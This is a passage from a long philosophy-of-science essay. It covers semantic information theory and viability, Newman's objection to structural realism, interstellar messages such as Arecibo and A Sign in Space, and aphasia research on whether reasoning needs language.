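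Anyone could work out the 30 degrees without mentioning information, but the theory provides a common unit for comparing a forager's sensor with a bird's memory. Sowinski and colleagues also measured how much lifetime each additional bit adds, and found that the gain peaks at the threshold. Well below it, an extra bit of accuracy doesn't save the forager, and well above it the extra accuracy is wasted.

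The model also shows a problem with the definition. Even a little sensor noise makes the forager take a slightly longer path to its food, so strictly speaking, any loss of accuracy reduces its viability. A perfect sensor transfers an unlimited amount of information, since a direction can be specified ever more finely, and the definition, taken literally, would count all of it as semantic. The figure of 2.6 bits depends on ignoring small losses of viability.

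Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, included such a tolerance in the definition, accepting any scrambling that reduced survival by no more than 10%. Their simulated bacterium lives on a grid of 10 by 10 squares, where a moving source releases nutrients. It starves after 20 steps without food. At each step it counts up to nine nutrients nearby, then keeps swimming straight if the count hasn't fallen and turns at random if it has. The group limited how high the bacterium could count.

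Survival barely fell when the bacterium could count only to four, but fell substantially when its limit was three or less. A limit of three was enough where food was scarcest, but the bacterium needed a limit of four where the source released two or three times as much. When there is more food, a bacterium that can count only to three reaches its limit too often to detect which way the nutrients are increasing.

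### Towards a laboratory test

The two tests above are computer simulations, as is most later work. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, review the field and report similar thresholds in two other models. One is Daisy-World, an imaginary planet whose living things help regulate its conditions, and the other is a network of oscillators that influence each other. They argue that using semantic information is one of the most distinctive features of life, and that scientists searching for life on other planets could look for it.

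One proposed experiment would use molecules that copy themselves. Researchers would put several kinds of these molecules in a reactor with a constant flow of fresh material, and switch between weak green light and strong orange light, which favour different kinds. After each switch, the mixture would still partly reflect the previous light. If the lights followed a pattern, this trace could work as a memory and increase the number of copies. The predicted increase is proportional to the mutual information between one light and the next. The experiment would measure growth, which researchers can at least count, rather than survival.

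Another possibility is synthetic cells, tiny compartments that researchers fill with molecules so that they do some of the things living cells do. *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life* distinguishes two kinds. A designer might build the first kind, which the paper calls machine-like, to release a drug when it detects chemicals from a tumour. The chemicals would mean "cancer" to the designer but nothing to the cell. The second kind would maintain itself, so signals could matter to it, but nobody has built one yet.

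Because existing synthetic cells aren't alive, researchers have replaced survival with success at a task. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* describes models in which the task is to make a toxin that kills cancer cells. In *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory*, Lekić, Zoofaghari and colleagues (2025) treat a cancer cell as the system, the drug around it as the environment, and the drug's effect as the measure of viability. This may help engineers avoid wasting the drug, but the goal is the doctor's. Kolchinsky and Wolpert had made the same objection to earlier theories, arguing that the information measured had meaning for the scientist who assigned the goal, not for the system itself.

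### What the scientist has to choose

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that their results depend on the choices in steps 1 to 4. Changing any of these choices can change the answer completely.

A honeybee that stings a bear usually dies. Information that a bear is at the hive therefore has a negative value if the system is the bee, because it leads the bee to sting, but a positive value if the system is the colony.

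The timescale matters just as much. In the world of five places, no agent can starve in fewer than five steps. So if viability is the chance of being alive after four steps, the agent has no semantic information.

The information the agent needs also depends on the starting distribution, even when its body and rules stay the same. If the food is always at 2, 3 or 4, the agent needs no information about it. If the food is always at 1 or 5, with equal probability, the agent needs 1 bit. If the food is equally likely to be at any position, the agent needs 1.37 bits.

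The hardest choice is how to measure viability. Low entropy is a poor stand-in for survival, since a crystal has low entropy too. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so by this measure a person who turned into a rhinoceros would not lose viability. They consider using the probability that the system is in a state in which it can maintain itself, but nobody can list those states even for *E. coli*. They also consider the distance from thermal equilibrium, but a system with energy flowing through it may have no equilibrium to measure from.

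The theory's supporters describe the choice of viability function in different ways. Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, write that the function emerges from the system's own dynamics. In 2018, Kolchinsky and Wolpert wrote that it is "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system". Both descriptions are partly right. A forager and its world determine how long it lives, but someone has to decide to measure its lifetime rather than, say, its number of offspring.

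A measure can depend on choices and still be useful. Shannon's entropy also depends on which alternatives one considers, as in the example of the lanterns in the steeple. Kolchinsky and Wolpert add that choosing survival is less arbitrary than choosing a goal such as profit, because a system must continue to exist to achieve almost any other goal. They also suggest choosing the boundaries, timescales and starting distributions that give the most semantic information, which could be a way of finding agents in nature. But they leave open which of their measures to maximise, and the viability function would still need its own justification.

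The objection is more serious for them than for Shannon, though, because he didn't claim to measure meaning. They wanted meaning to belong to the system, not the scientist. John Searle, who thinks information exists only relative to an observer, could point out that step 4 depends on an observer again.

### Whether such information can be false

Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that a system misrepresents the world when its information has a negative value, meaning the system would survive better without it. They changed the agent in their example so that it moves away from where its internal state places the food. The agent still has 2.32 bits of information, of which 1.37 are semantic, but the value is now about −13.7 bits.

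The agent's internal state matches the location of the food perfectly, but the agent uses it badly, so this doesn't look like a false belief. Colonel Conant made the opposite mistake in the case where he misread the lantern code and acted sensibly on the wrong message. A negative value can't distinguish between the two mistakes. True information can also be harmful. A mouse that smells cheese in a trap is right about the cheese, but would live longer if it couldn't smell it.

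Negative value also can't identify individual mistakes, because it is an average over many cases. Suppose the agent usually knows where the food is, but one time in ten its internal state is 1 when the food is at 5. Its information still has positive value overall. The content of the state is a set of probabilities, so state 1 means something like "the food is probably at 1 but may be at 5", which isn't false when the food is at 5. This is the disjunction problem again, because the mistake has become part of the meaning.

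Rovelli has a better answer. He says that one state of the bacterium means "food is on the left" and the other "food is on the right", and that the first is "not true" if the food is on the right. This gives the right result on each occasion. He infers these meanings from what the state makes the bacterium do and where the food would have to be for this to work. Correlation alone doesn't supply them. His approach is close to Millikan's account of the beaver's tail slap, but she looks at what helped the animal's ancestors, while a theory without history has to look at what would help the animal now.

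A defender of Kolchinsky and Wolpert could borrow this answer. The content of a state would be the condition under which the behaviour it causes preserves viability, and the state would be false when that condition doesn't hold. Their formulas don't include this definition, but they are compatible with it. Even with this change, the theory would distinguish the agent heading for place 2 from the one heading for place 4 only if the difference ever affected their survival.

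### Truths that help nobody survive

Someone who learns that there is no largest prime number understands a definite claim but is unlikely to live longer because of it. If a scrambling removed only this knowledge from everyone who has it, their chances of surviving the next year would be about the same. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, this knowledge would therefore contain hardly any semantic information.

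Mathematics poses a further problem, because a correlation requires alternatives. Rovelli points out that his definition concerns how things could be as well as how they are. Two things aren't correlated just because both are red. They are correlated if each could have been another colour, but both would have had to change together. There is no possible world with a largest prime, so nothing in a mathematician's brain can vary with whether there is one. The brain can correlate with the ink on a page or with what a teacher said, but that is information about the page or the teacher. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory also assigns no information to mathematical truths, for a similar reason.

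Rovelli anticipates the general objection, though not the one about mathematics. He admits that reading today's newspaper is unlikely to help him or his genes survive. He replies that information can be indirectly meaningful if it makes someone more likely to acquire other meaningful information, which can in turn lead to more. For example, someone who reads about distant events keeps up a habit through which they may one day learn of a coming flood.

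Counting information as meaningful whenever it could be useful makes the theory more plausible for newspapers, but it includes too much. Almost any information, even the number of floorboards in a room, could be useful in some situation. It also wrongly makes meaning depend on possible uses. Large primes now protect bank payments, but people understood theorems about primes for more than two thousand years before that, and the theorems' meaning didn't change when they became useful.

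Rovelli can reply that he only claimed to provide the first link. Survival may explain why brains capable of representation exist, and those brains can then represent things that have no bearing on survival, much as hands that evolved to grip branches can play the piano. That view is reasonable, but survival would then explain only the ability to represent, and something else would have to determine what a particular thought is about.

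## Whether equations describe the world without words

Physicists use equations to predict what particular things will do, so the equations seem to be about those things. Emanuel Diamant would answer that they describe only a pattern in the data, and that we need natural language to say what the pattern represents. He has a point, because one formula often fits several unrelated things.

### One formula, three machines

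Pull down a weight that hangs from a spring and let it go. The spring pulls it back towards its resting position with a force proportional to its distance $x$ from there. By Newton's second law, $mx'' = -kx$, where $m$ is the mass of the weight, $k$ is the stiffness of the spring and $x''$ is the acceleration. Dividing by $m$ gives

$$x'' = -\omega^2 x, \qquad \omega^2 = \frac{k}{m}.$$

The solutions are $x = A\cos(\omega t + \varphi)$, where $A$ is the size of the swing and $\varphi$ depends on when the clock started. Each cycle takes $2\pi/\omega$.

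A pendulum obeys $\theta'' = -(g/l)\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is its angle from the vertical, $l$ its length and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. For a small angle in radians, $\sin\theta$ is almost equal to $\theta$, so the equation becomes approximately $\theta'' = -(g/l)\theta$. When a charged capacitor discharges through a coil with negligible resistance, the charge obeys an equation of the same form. It flows back and forth, just as the pendulum swings from side to side.

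| System | What $x$ stands for | $\omega^2$ | Values that make $\omega^2 = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a spring | distance from rest, in metres | $k/m$ | stiffness 10 N/m, mass 1 kg |
| Pendulum | angle from the vertical, in radians | $g/l$ | length 0.98 m |
| Circuit | charge on the capacitor, in coulombs | $1/LC$ | coil ($L$) 10 henries, capacitor ($C$) 0.01 farads |

With these values, all three take just under two seconds per cycle. Someone given only the values of $x$ at successive moments could not tell which system they came from. Engineers once used this in analogue computers, where circuit voltages obeyed the same equations as, for example, a car's suspension.

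Even within one system, the formula doesn't determine which quantity it describes. Differentiating both sides shows that the weight's velocity obeys the same equation as its position, and so does the force on it. The units of $x$ don't matter either, since doubling every value of $x$ leaves the equation true. Only the unit of time affects the formula, because 10 per second squared is 36,000 per minute squared.

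So a physicist who wants to describe the spring has to add that $x$ is the weight's distance from its resting position, because its height above the floor wouldn't obey the equation. The physicist also has to give the units and a way of measuring, such as a ruler and a clock, and say when the equation holds. For example, a pendulum that swings out to 60 degrees takes about 7% longer per cycle than the small-swing formula predicts.

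In *What Was the Syntax-Semantics Debate in the Philosophy of Science About?*, Lutz (2015) quotes Rudolf Carnap's example of such an addition, in which the symbol $lg(x,t)$ stands for the length in centimetres of the body $x$ at the time $t$. A defender of Diamant would point out that Carnap used ordinary words to connect the symbol to the length.

### Newman's objection

Some philosophers would leave out the additions, because they think structure is all that science can know. The history of physics gives them some support. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light glass reflects by assuming that light is a vibration in an elastic medium filling space. There is no such medium, but physicists still use his equations.

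This view is called structural realism. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) traces it to the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, and recounts a thought experiment by Moritz Schlick, who founded the Vienna Circle of philosophers. Schlick imagined a world in which experiences were inverted but kept all their relations to one another. An intelligent being there would discover the same laws of nature as we do.

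Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know the qualities of our own perceptions, but only the structure of everything we don't perceive. The mathematician Max Newman compared this structural knowledge to what one could tell a blind man about a picture. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), he found Russell's view attractive but argued that it leaves almost nothing to know about the unperceived world.

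Two systems have the same structure if one can pair off their members so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are. In Newman's example of four people, A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, but A and C are strangers, and so are B and D. If one draws a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other, the lines form a ring.

Four people make six pairs, and each pair may or may not be acquainted, so there are $2^6 = 64$ possible patterns. Only 3 of them are rings, one for each person who could be the stranger opposite A. Learning that *acquaintance* forms a ring among these people rules out the other 61 patterns. If all 64 were equally likely, this would provide $\log_2(64/3)$, or about 4.4, bits of information.

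Suppose someone learns only that *some relation* forms a ring among the four. In Russell's logic a relation amounts to a set of pairs, and the set containing AB, BC, CD and DA exists whoever the four people are, even if none of them has ever met. So this claim rules out none of the 64 patterns and carries no bits. It could be false only if there were the wrong number of people, since three people can't form a ring of four.

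Russell's theory allowed him to claim only that some relation among unperceived events has a certain structure. Newman concluded that, on this theory, Russell could know nothing about those events except how many there were. The same argument applies to the spring equation, $x'' = -10x$. Some quantity connected with the North Church steeple obeys it, because one can assign the steeple the number $\cos(\sqrt{10}\,t)$ at every moment $t$. But as far as anyone knows, the steeple's distance from the vertical does not obey it.

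Russell wrote to Newman on 24 April 1928 that he had not really meant to say that we know only structure. He had always assumed that our perceptions and the physical world are connected in space and time. How much he conceded is open to dispute, since Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the published letter is missing a crucial "not".

### How to say more than a number

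One reply, which Newman considered, is that not every set of pairs counts as a relation. He imagined four events called $a$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and a structure in which $a$ is related to each of the others but they are not related to each other. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces this structure. It is more than a list of pairs, but it is plainly trivial. Russell could answer that he meant only *important* relations, but Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when all we know about them is which things they hold between.

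David Lewis and other later philosophers argued that some properties and relations are *natural*, such as having a certain mass, while others are arbitrary groupings. If this is a fact about the world, it holds whether or not we have a test for it. The claim "Some natural relation forms a ring among these four things" could then be false, so it conveys something. I think this answers Newman well, but it doesn't help with the three machines, because distance, angle and charge are all natural quantities and all obey the formula.

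Another reply keeps the ordinary meaning of words for things we can observe, and leaves only the rest to structure. Suppose a box has a switch and a lamp. A theory of the box might be that its inner part gets hot whenever the switch is on, and that the lamp lights whenever the inner part is hot. If we replace "hot" with "in some state or other", the claim becomes that there is some state that the inner part is in whenever the switch is on, and that the lamp lights whenever the inner part is in that state. If the lamp does light whenever the switch is on, this is automatically true, since "being inside the box while the switch is on" is such a state. So the claim amounts to no more than that the lamp lights whenever the switch is on and that the box has an inner part. Demopoulos and Friedman drew this conclusion for scientific theories in general in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis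 of Matter*. An empiricist may be content with it, but Russell wanted to know about the things we cannot observe.

Votsis replies in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that Newman fails to show that structural claims are uninformative. Scientific practice gives Votsis some support, because physicists never assert only that some relation or other has a certain structure. They get the structure by measuring something, and they know what they measured, but this means they know more than the structure.

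One could also add more equations. The charge in a circuit is linked to magnetic fields in ways that the stretch of a spring is not, so a large enough theory would distinguish the two by their places in it. Newman's argument would then apply to the whole theory. The physicist Max Tegmark accepts this consequence in *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), where he holds that the physical world is a mathematical structure, so the structure alone is the theory. *Some comments on "The Mathematical Universe"* (2009) objects that physical relations need physical things to stand in them. Even if Tegmark is right, a physicist with the complete structure would still have to find out which part of it was on the laboratory bench, much as someone with a perfect map of a city still has to find out where they are standing.

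### Pointing and measuring

We can try to find out what an equation's symbols refer to by looking. Newman remarked that if we knew only that some objects exist, we could not even say "let this be $a$ and that $b$", because we could not explain which objects "this" and "that" referred to. People can say it about four acquaintances in a room, since they can see and point to them. Pointing is still ambiguous, as someone who points at a spring might mean its length, its colour or the metal. A ruler removes some of the ambiguity, because its readings change with the spring's length and not with its colour.

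Measuring is not a matter of bare contact, however. Bas van Fraassen, a Dutch-American philosopher of science, stresses that theory largely determines what counts as measuring a quantity. Van Fraassen (2020), in *Supervenience, Logic, and Empirical Content*, gives Newtonian mass as an example, because physicists calculate it with Newton's own laws. Astronauts in orbit can't use bathroom scales, so they sit on a device that swings them on a spring and times the cycle. The mass is

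$$m = \frac{kT^2}{4\pi^2},$$

where $T$ is the time per cycle. This is the spring equation again, rearranged.

Van Fraassen adapts a test from the philosopher Clark Glymour that shows why this isn't circular. Measurements support a hypothesis, relative to a theory, if the theory and the measurements together imply it, and if the measurements could have come out differently and contradicted it. Suppose the spring's stiffness is 10 N/m and the hypothesis is that the weight has a mass between 0.9 and 1.1 kg. A cycle of 1.99 seconds gives a mass of 1.0 kg, which supports the hypothesis. A cycle of 3 seconds would have given 2.3 kg and refuted it.

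So the meaning of $m$ depends partly on equations and partly on what people do with springs and clocks. As Bohr stressed, words help people agree on a procedure. But the test depends on the clock's reading, and a clock keeps time whether or not anyone describes it.

### Sentences or models

Some philosophers have also tried to remove language from physical theories by denying that theories consist of sentences. Carnap, whose approach dominated until the 1960s, wrote a theory as a set of sentences in a logical language and connected some of its terms directly with observations. On the rival view, a theory is a family of mathematical structures, called models. The theory of the spring is then the collection of all the cosine curves that solve the equation, one for each size of swing and starting time, rather than the equation itself. Someone could describe the same collection in English or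 Japanese. Van Fraassen, who did much to popularize this view, thought it a mistake to confuse a theory with its formulation in a particular language.

Halvorson (2011), in *What scientific theories could not be*, argued that comparing theories by their families of models gives wrong results about which theories are the same. Lutz gives a short version of one of Halvorson's examples, which a lantern can illustrate. According to one theory, there is exactly one thing. Another theory adds that if the thing is lit, it is hung up. A lit lantern standing on the floor would refute only the second theory.

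If we remove the words "lit" and "hung up", a model is one object with two unnamed properties, and the object has neither, one or both. The theory that there is exactly one thing allows all three cases, and so does the other theory, because it allows a lantern to be hung up and unlit. Without those words, the two theories therefore have the same family of models, although the theories differ.

On this view, equivalent theories can also count as different. A mathematician can describe the addition of whole numbers with a symbol for addition alone, or add a symbol for zero. The extra symbol adds no content, because zero is the number that changes nothing when added. But a model of the first description has two items, the numbers and addition, while a model of the second has zero as a third. In physics, Heisenberg's version of quantum mechanics uses matrices and Schrödinger's uses waves. Physicists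 regard them as the same theory, although an algebra of matrices does not have the structure of a space of waves.

Glymour replied that the models should keep their labels, so that everyone knows which property "lit" names. That solves the problem about the lantern, but Halvorson (2013), in *The semantic view, if plausible, is syntactic*, answered that the labels bring language back. Van Fraassen protested that he had never hoped to do without language, and that Halvorson had ignored how theories represent the world. Lutz reports him saying that treating a theory as a family of structures is like treating the Mona Lisa as a piece of wood. He is right that structures alone are not a theory. *What Scientific Theories Could Not Be (Halvorson)* (2012), a post on the logic blog M-Phi, makes a similar point against the models view, arguing that a theory has to be true or false and a model is neither.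 A cosine curve, for example, can't be false until somebody claims that a particular weight follows it.

Lutz thinks the two sides have almost nothing left to disagree about. Defenders of models can avoid names by putting the properties in a fixed order, so that the first property in one model corresponds to the first in another. But "first" and "second" then serve as names, just as "lit" and "hung up" do. Lutz also notes that both sides need some connection with the world. Without an interpretation, a set of sentences can determine at most how many things there are, which is Newman's result again.

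Halvorson's argument shows that theories need labels, but the language he reintroduces is a list of symbols from predicate logic, not English. A connection to a sensor might be enough to give the label "lit" its meaning, as with the symbol on a moisture detector's panel.

### Messages without a shared language

If mathematics and some common contact with the world are enough, strangers with no shared language should be able to use them to communicate. In 1960 the Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed a language of radio signals for this purpose, called Lincos, from *lingua cosmica*. The first lessons teach arithmetic through examples, such as five pulses, then an unfamiliar signal, then three pulses. After enough examples, a recipient might work out that the unfamiliar signal means "is greater than". To teach units of time, Lincos pairs a pulse with the number of seconds it lasts.

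Later lessons contain short scenes. In one, a character asks another to solve $4x = 10$. The questioner responds to the answer 10/4 with *Mal* and to 5/2 with *Ben*. Since 10/4 is correct but not in its simplest form, a careful recipient could infer that *Mal* means "bad" and not "false".

Freudenthal does not have to translate his first words, because the signal contains samples of what they stand for. For example, five pulses show the number five, and a one-second pulse shows how long a second is. However, he assumed the recipients would think much as humans do. A recipient who generalised differently from the examples could agree with every lesson so far and still misunderstand the next one.

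On 16 November 1974, astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a picture made of 1,679 bits towards M13, a cluster of stars about 25,000 light years away. Since $1{,}679 = 23 \times 73$ and both factors are prime, a recipient can arrange the bits in a rectangle in only two ways, and only the one with 73 rows of 23 bits shows the picture. It includes the numbers from 1 to 10, the atomic numbers of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and phosphorus, and a human figure.

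The number 14 next to the figure gives its height in wavelengths of the radio signal. Each wavelength is 12.6 centimetres, so the height is about 1.76 metres. Recipients would not need to know what a metre is, because they could measure the wavelength of the signal they received. But the picture does not show that the wavelength is the unit, so they would have to guess. No reply could arrive for about 50,000 years, so it is still untested whether recipients would guess correctly.

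Bits alone cannot convey some things. The American writer Martin Gardner asked how anyone could explain "left" to a distant civilisation. A picture doesn't help, because recipients who fill in the rows from the wrong side see its mirror image. Physicists long thought that no experiment could help either. In 1957 Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues found that cobalt nuclei lined up in a magnetic field emit more electrons in one direction than in the other, in a way that distinguishes left from right. Senders could therefore describe the experiment and let the recipients carry it out, which would connect "left" with something in the recipients' own laboratory. Recipients made of antimatter would get left and right backwards.

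### A Sign in Space

A 2023 simulation tested recipients who did not know what the message was. The artist Daniela de Paulis designed the message with a small group of astronomers and computer scientists. According to De Paulis, Forget and colleagues (2024), in *Global Outreach and Cultural Impact of A Sign in Space*, a European Space Agency (ESA) spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted it on 24 May 2023. ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) reports that 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the raw radio data in ten days. They displayed it as an image of white dots in five clusters on a black background and called it the Starmap.

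They had the bits and a picture almost at once, but they didn't know what the picture showed. ESA says people proposed hundreds of interpretations, including translations into braille and Morse code. Ken and Keli Chaffin, a father and daughter in the United States, found the intended picture on 7 June 2024, more than a year after the transmission.

They treated the Starmap as the starting position of a process. According to the father's account, which de Paulis published in *A Sign in Space Message Decoded*, the message's header contained the instructions. The program divides the grid into blocks of two by two cells. In each block with exactly one white pixel, that pixel moves to the next corner anticlockwise. The program then repeats this step with a new division into blocks. The number of white pixels stays at 625 throughout. After 6,625 steps they form diagrams of five amino acids, and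 one step later the picture breaks up again. The diagrams represent atoms by groups of 1, 6, 7 or 8 pixels, the atomic numbers of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen.

The Chaffins had no translation, and their result is very unlikely to be an accident, since a wrong rule would hardly turn scattered dots into recognisable molecules. But the test was easier than a real one because the senders and solvers were all human, and the diagrams use single and double lines for chemical bonds, as human chemists do. Even with these advantages, most of the thousands of people who tried did not succeed.

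Green Bank Observatory's *A Sign in Space* and ESA both stress that the meaning of the message is still open, and ESA asks whether it is a recipe for destruction or a peaceful message. But the picture already has content, since it shows amino acids and would be wrong if carbon had seven protons. Nobody can tell from it why someone sent it, which is closer to what Paul Grice meant by non-natural meaning. Words might not have settled that either, because if the spacecraft had transmitted the names of five amino acids in English, people would still be asking what the senders wanted.

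Researchers who received a real signal would first have to determine whether it carries a message at all. *Teaching Machines to Recognize a Message From the Stars* (Blue Marble Space, 2026) describes how the computer scientist John Elliott looks for mathematical features shared by human languages, dolphin whistles and languages invented by robots. Such features could indicate that a signal is a message without revealing what it is about.

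### Following the cable

Equations need something besides mathematics to describe a particular part of the world. The evidence doesn't support Diamant's view that this must be natural language, since contact with the quantity itself can serve the purpose. In the Arecibo message the wavelength provides a unit of length, in Lincos a pulse provides a unit of time, and in a laboratory a ruler connects $x$ with the length of a spring.

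One sentence can tell a stranger that $x$ is the charge on the capacitor, which they might otherwise need dozens of experiments to work out. Physical contact always leaves several possibilities open. For example, a voltmeter on the capacitor responds to both the charge and the voltage, which rise and fall together. But physicists can separate the two by replacing the capacitor with a larger one, which holds more charge at the same voltage. A defender of natural language can point out that these physicists all speak one, so laboratories can't show whether someone without a language could set up a measurement.

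Suppose a computer uses the formula to predict the position of a weight on a spring from a sensor's readings, and its screen has the label "spring". Someone then unplugs the sensor and connects the computer to a circuit with the same value of $\omega$. The predictions are still correct, but they now describe a charge. An engineer who trusts the label will be wrong about what the numbers describe, and could correct the mistake by following the cable.

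## Whether people can think without language

The physicists who connect equations with springs and circuits all speak a language, so their work can't show whether someone without one could do the same. Aphasia, the loss of language through a stroke or another brain injury, provides a partial test. If people with severe aphasia can still reason, a person can have meaningful thoughts without using a natural language at the time. This would count against the idea that people reason by running through sentences in their heads. It would not refute Donald Davidson, who thought that a creature acquires the concept of belief by communicating, because people with aphasia had already acquired it that way before their injury.

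### Arithmetic without grammar

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men, S.A., S.O. and P.R., with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. The men could still match most single words to pictures, but they had lost their grammar. In one test they heard or read a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between a picture of that event and one in which the lion killed the man. They scored between 32 and 49 out of 100, where guessing would give about 50.

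Order also matters in subtraction, since 59 − 13 is 46 but 13 − 59 is −46. Out of 40 subtractions, many reversed in this way, the men got 40, 35 and 37 right. Brackets resemble a clause inside a sentence. Someone who ignores them in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. On 64 such problems the men scored 45, 52 and 43, and only seven of their mistakes came from ignoring the brackets. They also had to write a number between two whole numbers, then a larger one still below the upper limit, and so on. S.O., a former university professor, went from 2.9 to 2.99 and 2.995, then to 2.997 and 2.999, before adding nines again.

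They probably weren't doing the sums in English in their heads. All three used numerals perfectly when counting out or labelling quantities up to 20. But S.A. picked the right numeral for a spoken number between 20 and 100 less than half the time, and S.O. could write the correct word for a quantity only 14% of the time. Anyone who calculated in number words they handled this badly would make constant mistakes, yet S.A. got 76 of 80 ordinary sums right.

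Varley and colleagues left two explanations open. Mathematics may have its own mechanism for handling structure, or mathematics and language may share one that people with aphasia can still use with numerals but not with words. The second explanation would help someone who thinks that reasoning depends on the ability behind grammar, but not someone who thinks that reasoning takes place in English.

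### Rules and patterns

Two decades later, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought*, tested the logical reasoning of two men with severe aphasia. They were S.A., apparently the same man, now 78, and G.S., who was 50. Both scored at or near chance on sentences in which either party could be the one acting, such as "The diver splashed the dolphin".

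In the first task, each man had to work out a hidden rule from examples of how it changed lists of numbers. If 1 2 3 becomes 3 2 1, and 8 6 becomes 6 8, then 5 9 2 should become 2 9 5. Other rules added 2 to every number or removed repeated numbers. The men wrote their answers, and testing on a rule stopped after four correct answers in a row. G.S. solved 39 of 40 rules and S.A. solved 19 of 25. Forty people of similar age without brain damage tried ten rules each, and neither man's score differed significantly from theirs. S.A. may still have a modest deficit, because comparing one person with a group can detect only large differences.

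The second task was a standard matrix reasoning test, in which one picks from five options the geometric pattern that completes an array. S.A. got 25 of 30 right and G.S. got 26. These scores are 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages, so each man did better than about 95% of people his age.

G.S. also drew some of the rules he had found, and MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that the patients could convey rules with gestures as well as sketches. This makes it less likely that they were only continuing a pattern by feel.

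A single clear exception is enough to refute the claim that such reasoning requires language, so the sample of two matters less than how much language the men had left. Kean and colleagues wanted severe cases because a patient with milder aphasia might reason with whatever remained of the language areas. In 2005, though, S.A. still understood most single words and could write the names of 24 out of 60 pictures. So the results suggest the men weren't reasoning in sentences, but don't rule out some help from words. But words without grammar would be little help with one of the rules G.S. drew, which was to insert each number's position after it.

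S.A. has also had about thirty years to find unusual ways of solving problems, so his success doesn't show how other people solve them. Kean and colleagues therefore scanned healthy adults as well.

### The language network during reasoning

The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Kean and colleagues first had 29 adults read sentences and lists of invented words to locate each person's language network, the areas mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond to words and sentences. They then measured how much more this network responded to a demanding version of each reasoning task than to an easier one.

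| Task | People | Comparison | Extra response (% signal change) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 29 | sentences against lists of invented words | 1.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Inferring rules | 17 | finding a rule against applying a known one | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Deduction | 23 | harder against easier syllogisms | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Patterns | 17 | harder against easier patterns | 0.15 | 0.12 |

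An easier syllogism might have the premises that if a block is large, it isn't yellow, and that the block is large. It follows that the block isn't yellow. In a harder one, the second premise is that the block is yellow, and one has to work backwards to conclude that it isn't large. Half of the problems used invented words, as in "If the tep is ag".

The language network's extra response when people inferred rules was statistically reliable but only about a sixth of its response to sentences. While people were looking for a rule, the network responded no more than it did to lists of invented words.

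The result for deduction is harder to interpret, because people had to read the syllogisms, which itself activates the language network. The network responded strongly to both kinds of syllogism, so in principle it could have done an equal amount of reasoning in both. But it responded about as much to ordinary sentences of similar length that required no deduction, which suggests it did little beyond processing the sentences. People also made more mistakes and took longer on the harder syllogisms, and certain frontal and parietal areas outside the language network responded more to them. Rules and patterns engaged a different set of areas, the multiple demand network, which becomes active in many kinds of difficult task.

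The evidence on deduction is still weaker than the evidence on rules. The two men with aphasia couldn't attempt the syllogisms, which are made of sentences, and matrix puzzles mix deduction with guessing. Kean and colleagues want more tests of pure deduction without words. They also acknowledge that fMRI might miss a brief contribution from the language network.

### Logic and mathematics in other scans

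Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009), in *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference*, compared two kinds of inference in 15 students with no training in logic. One kind depended on words such as "if" and "or". For example, "If both X and Z then not Y" implies that if Y, then either not X or not Z. The other depended on grammar, as when "It was X that Y saw Z take" implies that Y saw Z taking X. The students also checked the same sentences for grammatical mistakes, so that Monti and colleagues could subtract the brain activity due to reading.

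The inferences from grammar added activity in the language areas, while those from logic added it only in two areas near the front of the brain. Kean and colleagues object that a grammar task like this one also activates areas that respond to mental effort in general, so it doesn't isolate language well. They therefore located the language network by having people read.

Language seems likely to matter in mathematics, since mathematicians listen to sentences about it and then think about them. Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other academics. The participants heard a statement, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant", and had four seconds to decide whether it was true, false or meaningless. Other statements tested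 general knowledge of history and nature, for instance whether the ancient Greeks enslaved citizens who couldn't pay their debts. The mathematicians found both kinds about equally hard. They judged 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the general knowledge statements correctly.

Thinking about mathematics activated frontal, parietal and lower temporal areas on both sides of the mathematicians' brains. These areas hardly overlapped with those that responded to sentences, but they did overlap with those that both groups used for simple sums and recognising numerals. The mathematicians used the same areas for geometry, algebra, analysis and topology, even when Amalric and Dehaene left out every statement that referred to numbers.

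Other scans have found more overlap. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Computation of Hierarchical Tree Structures in Mathematics* (Nakai and Sakai, 2014) found activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, part of which is a classic language area, during arithmetic with nested steps. The review *Hierarchical processing in the prefrontal cortex in a variety of cognitive domains* describes a similar result from a study that matched formulas and sentences for complexity, and calls the question controversial. According to *Algebra dissociates from arithmetic in the brain semantic network*, algebra relies more than arithmetic does on areas that process meaning.

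Some of this overlap may come from averaging, because the position of the language areas differs between people and a group average can blur neighbouring areas together. Amalric and Dehaene saw a very small overlap in one left frontal area in their group images, but it wasn't significant when they examined individuals. Activity in an area during a task also doesn't prove that the task needs that area. S.A. and P.R. could multiply although each had lost the angular gyrus, a region that earlier scans had linked to multiplication.

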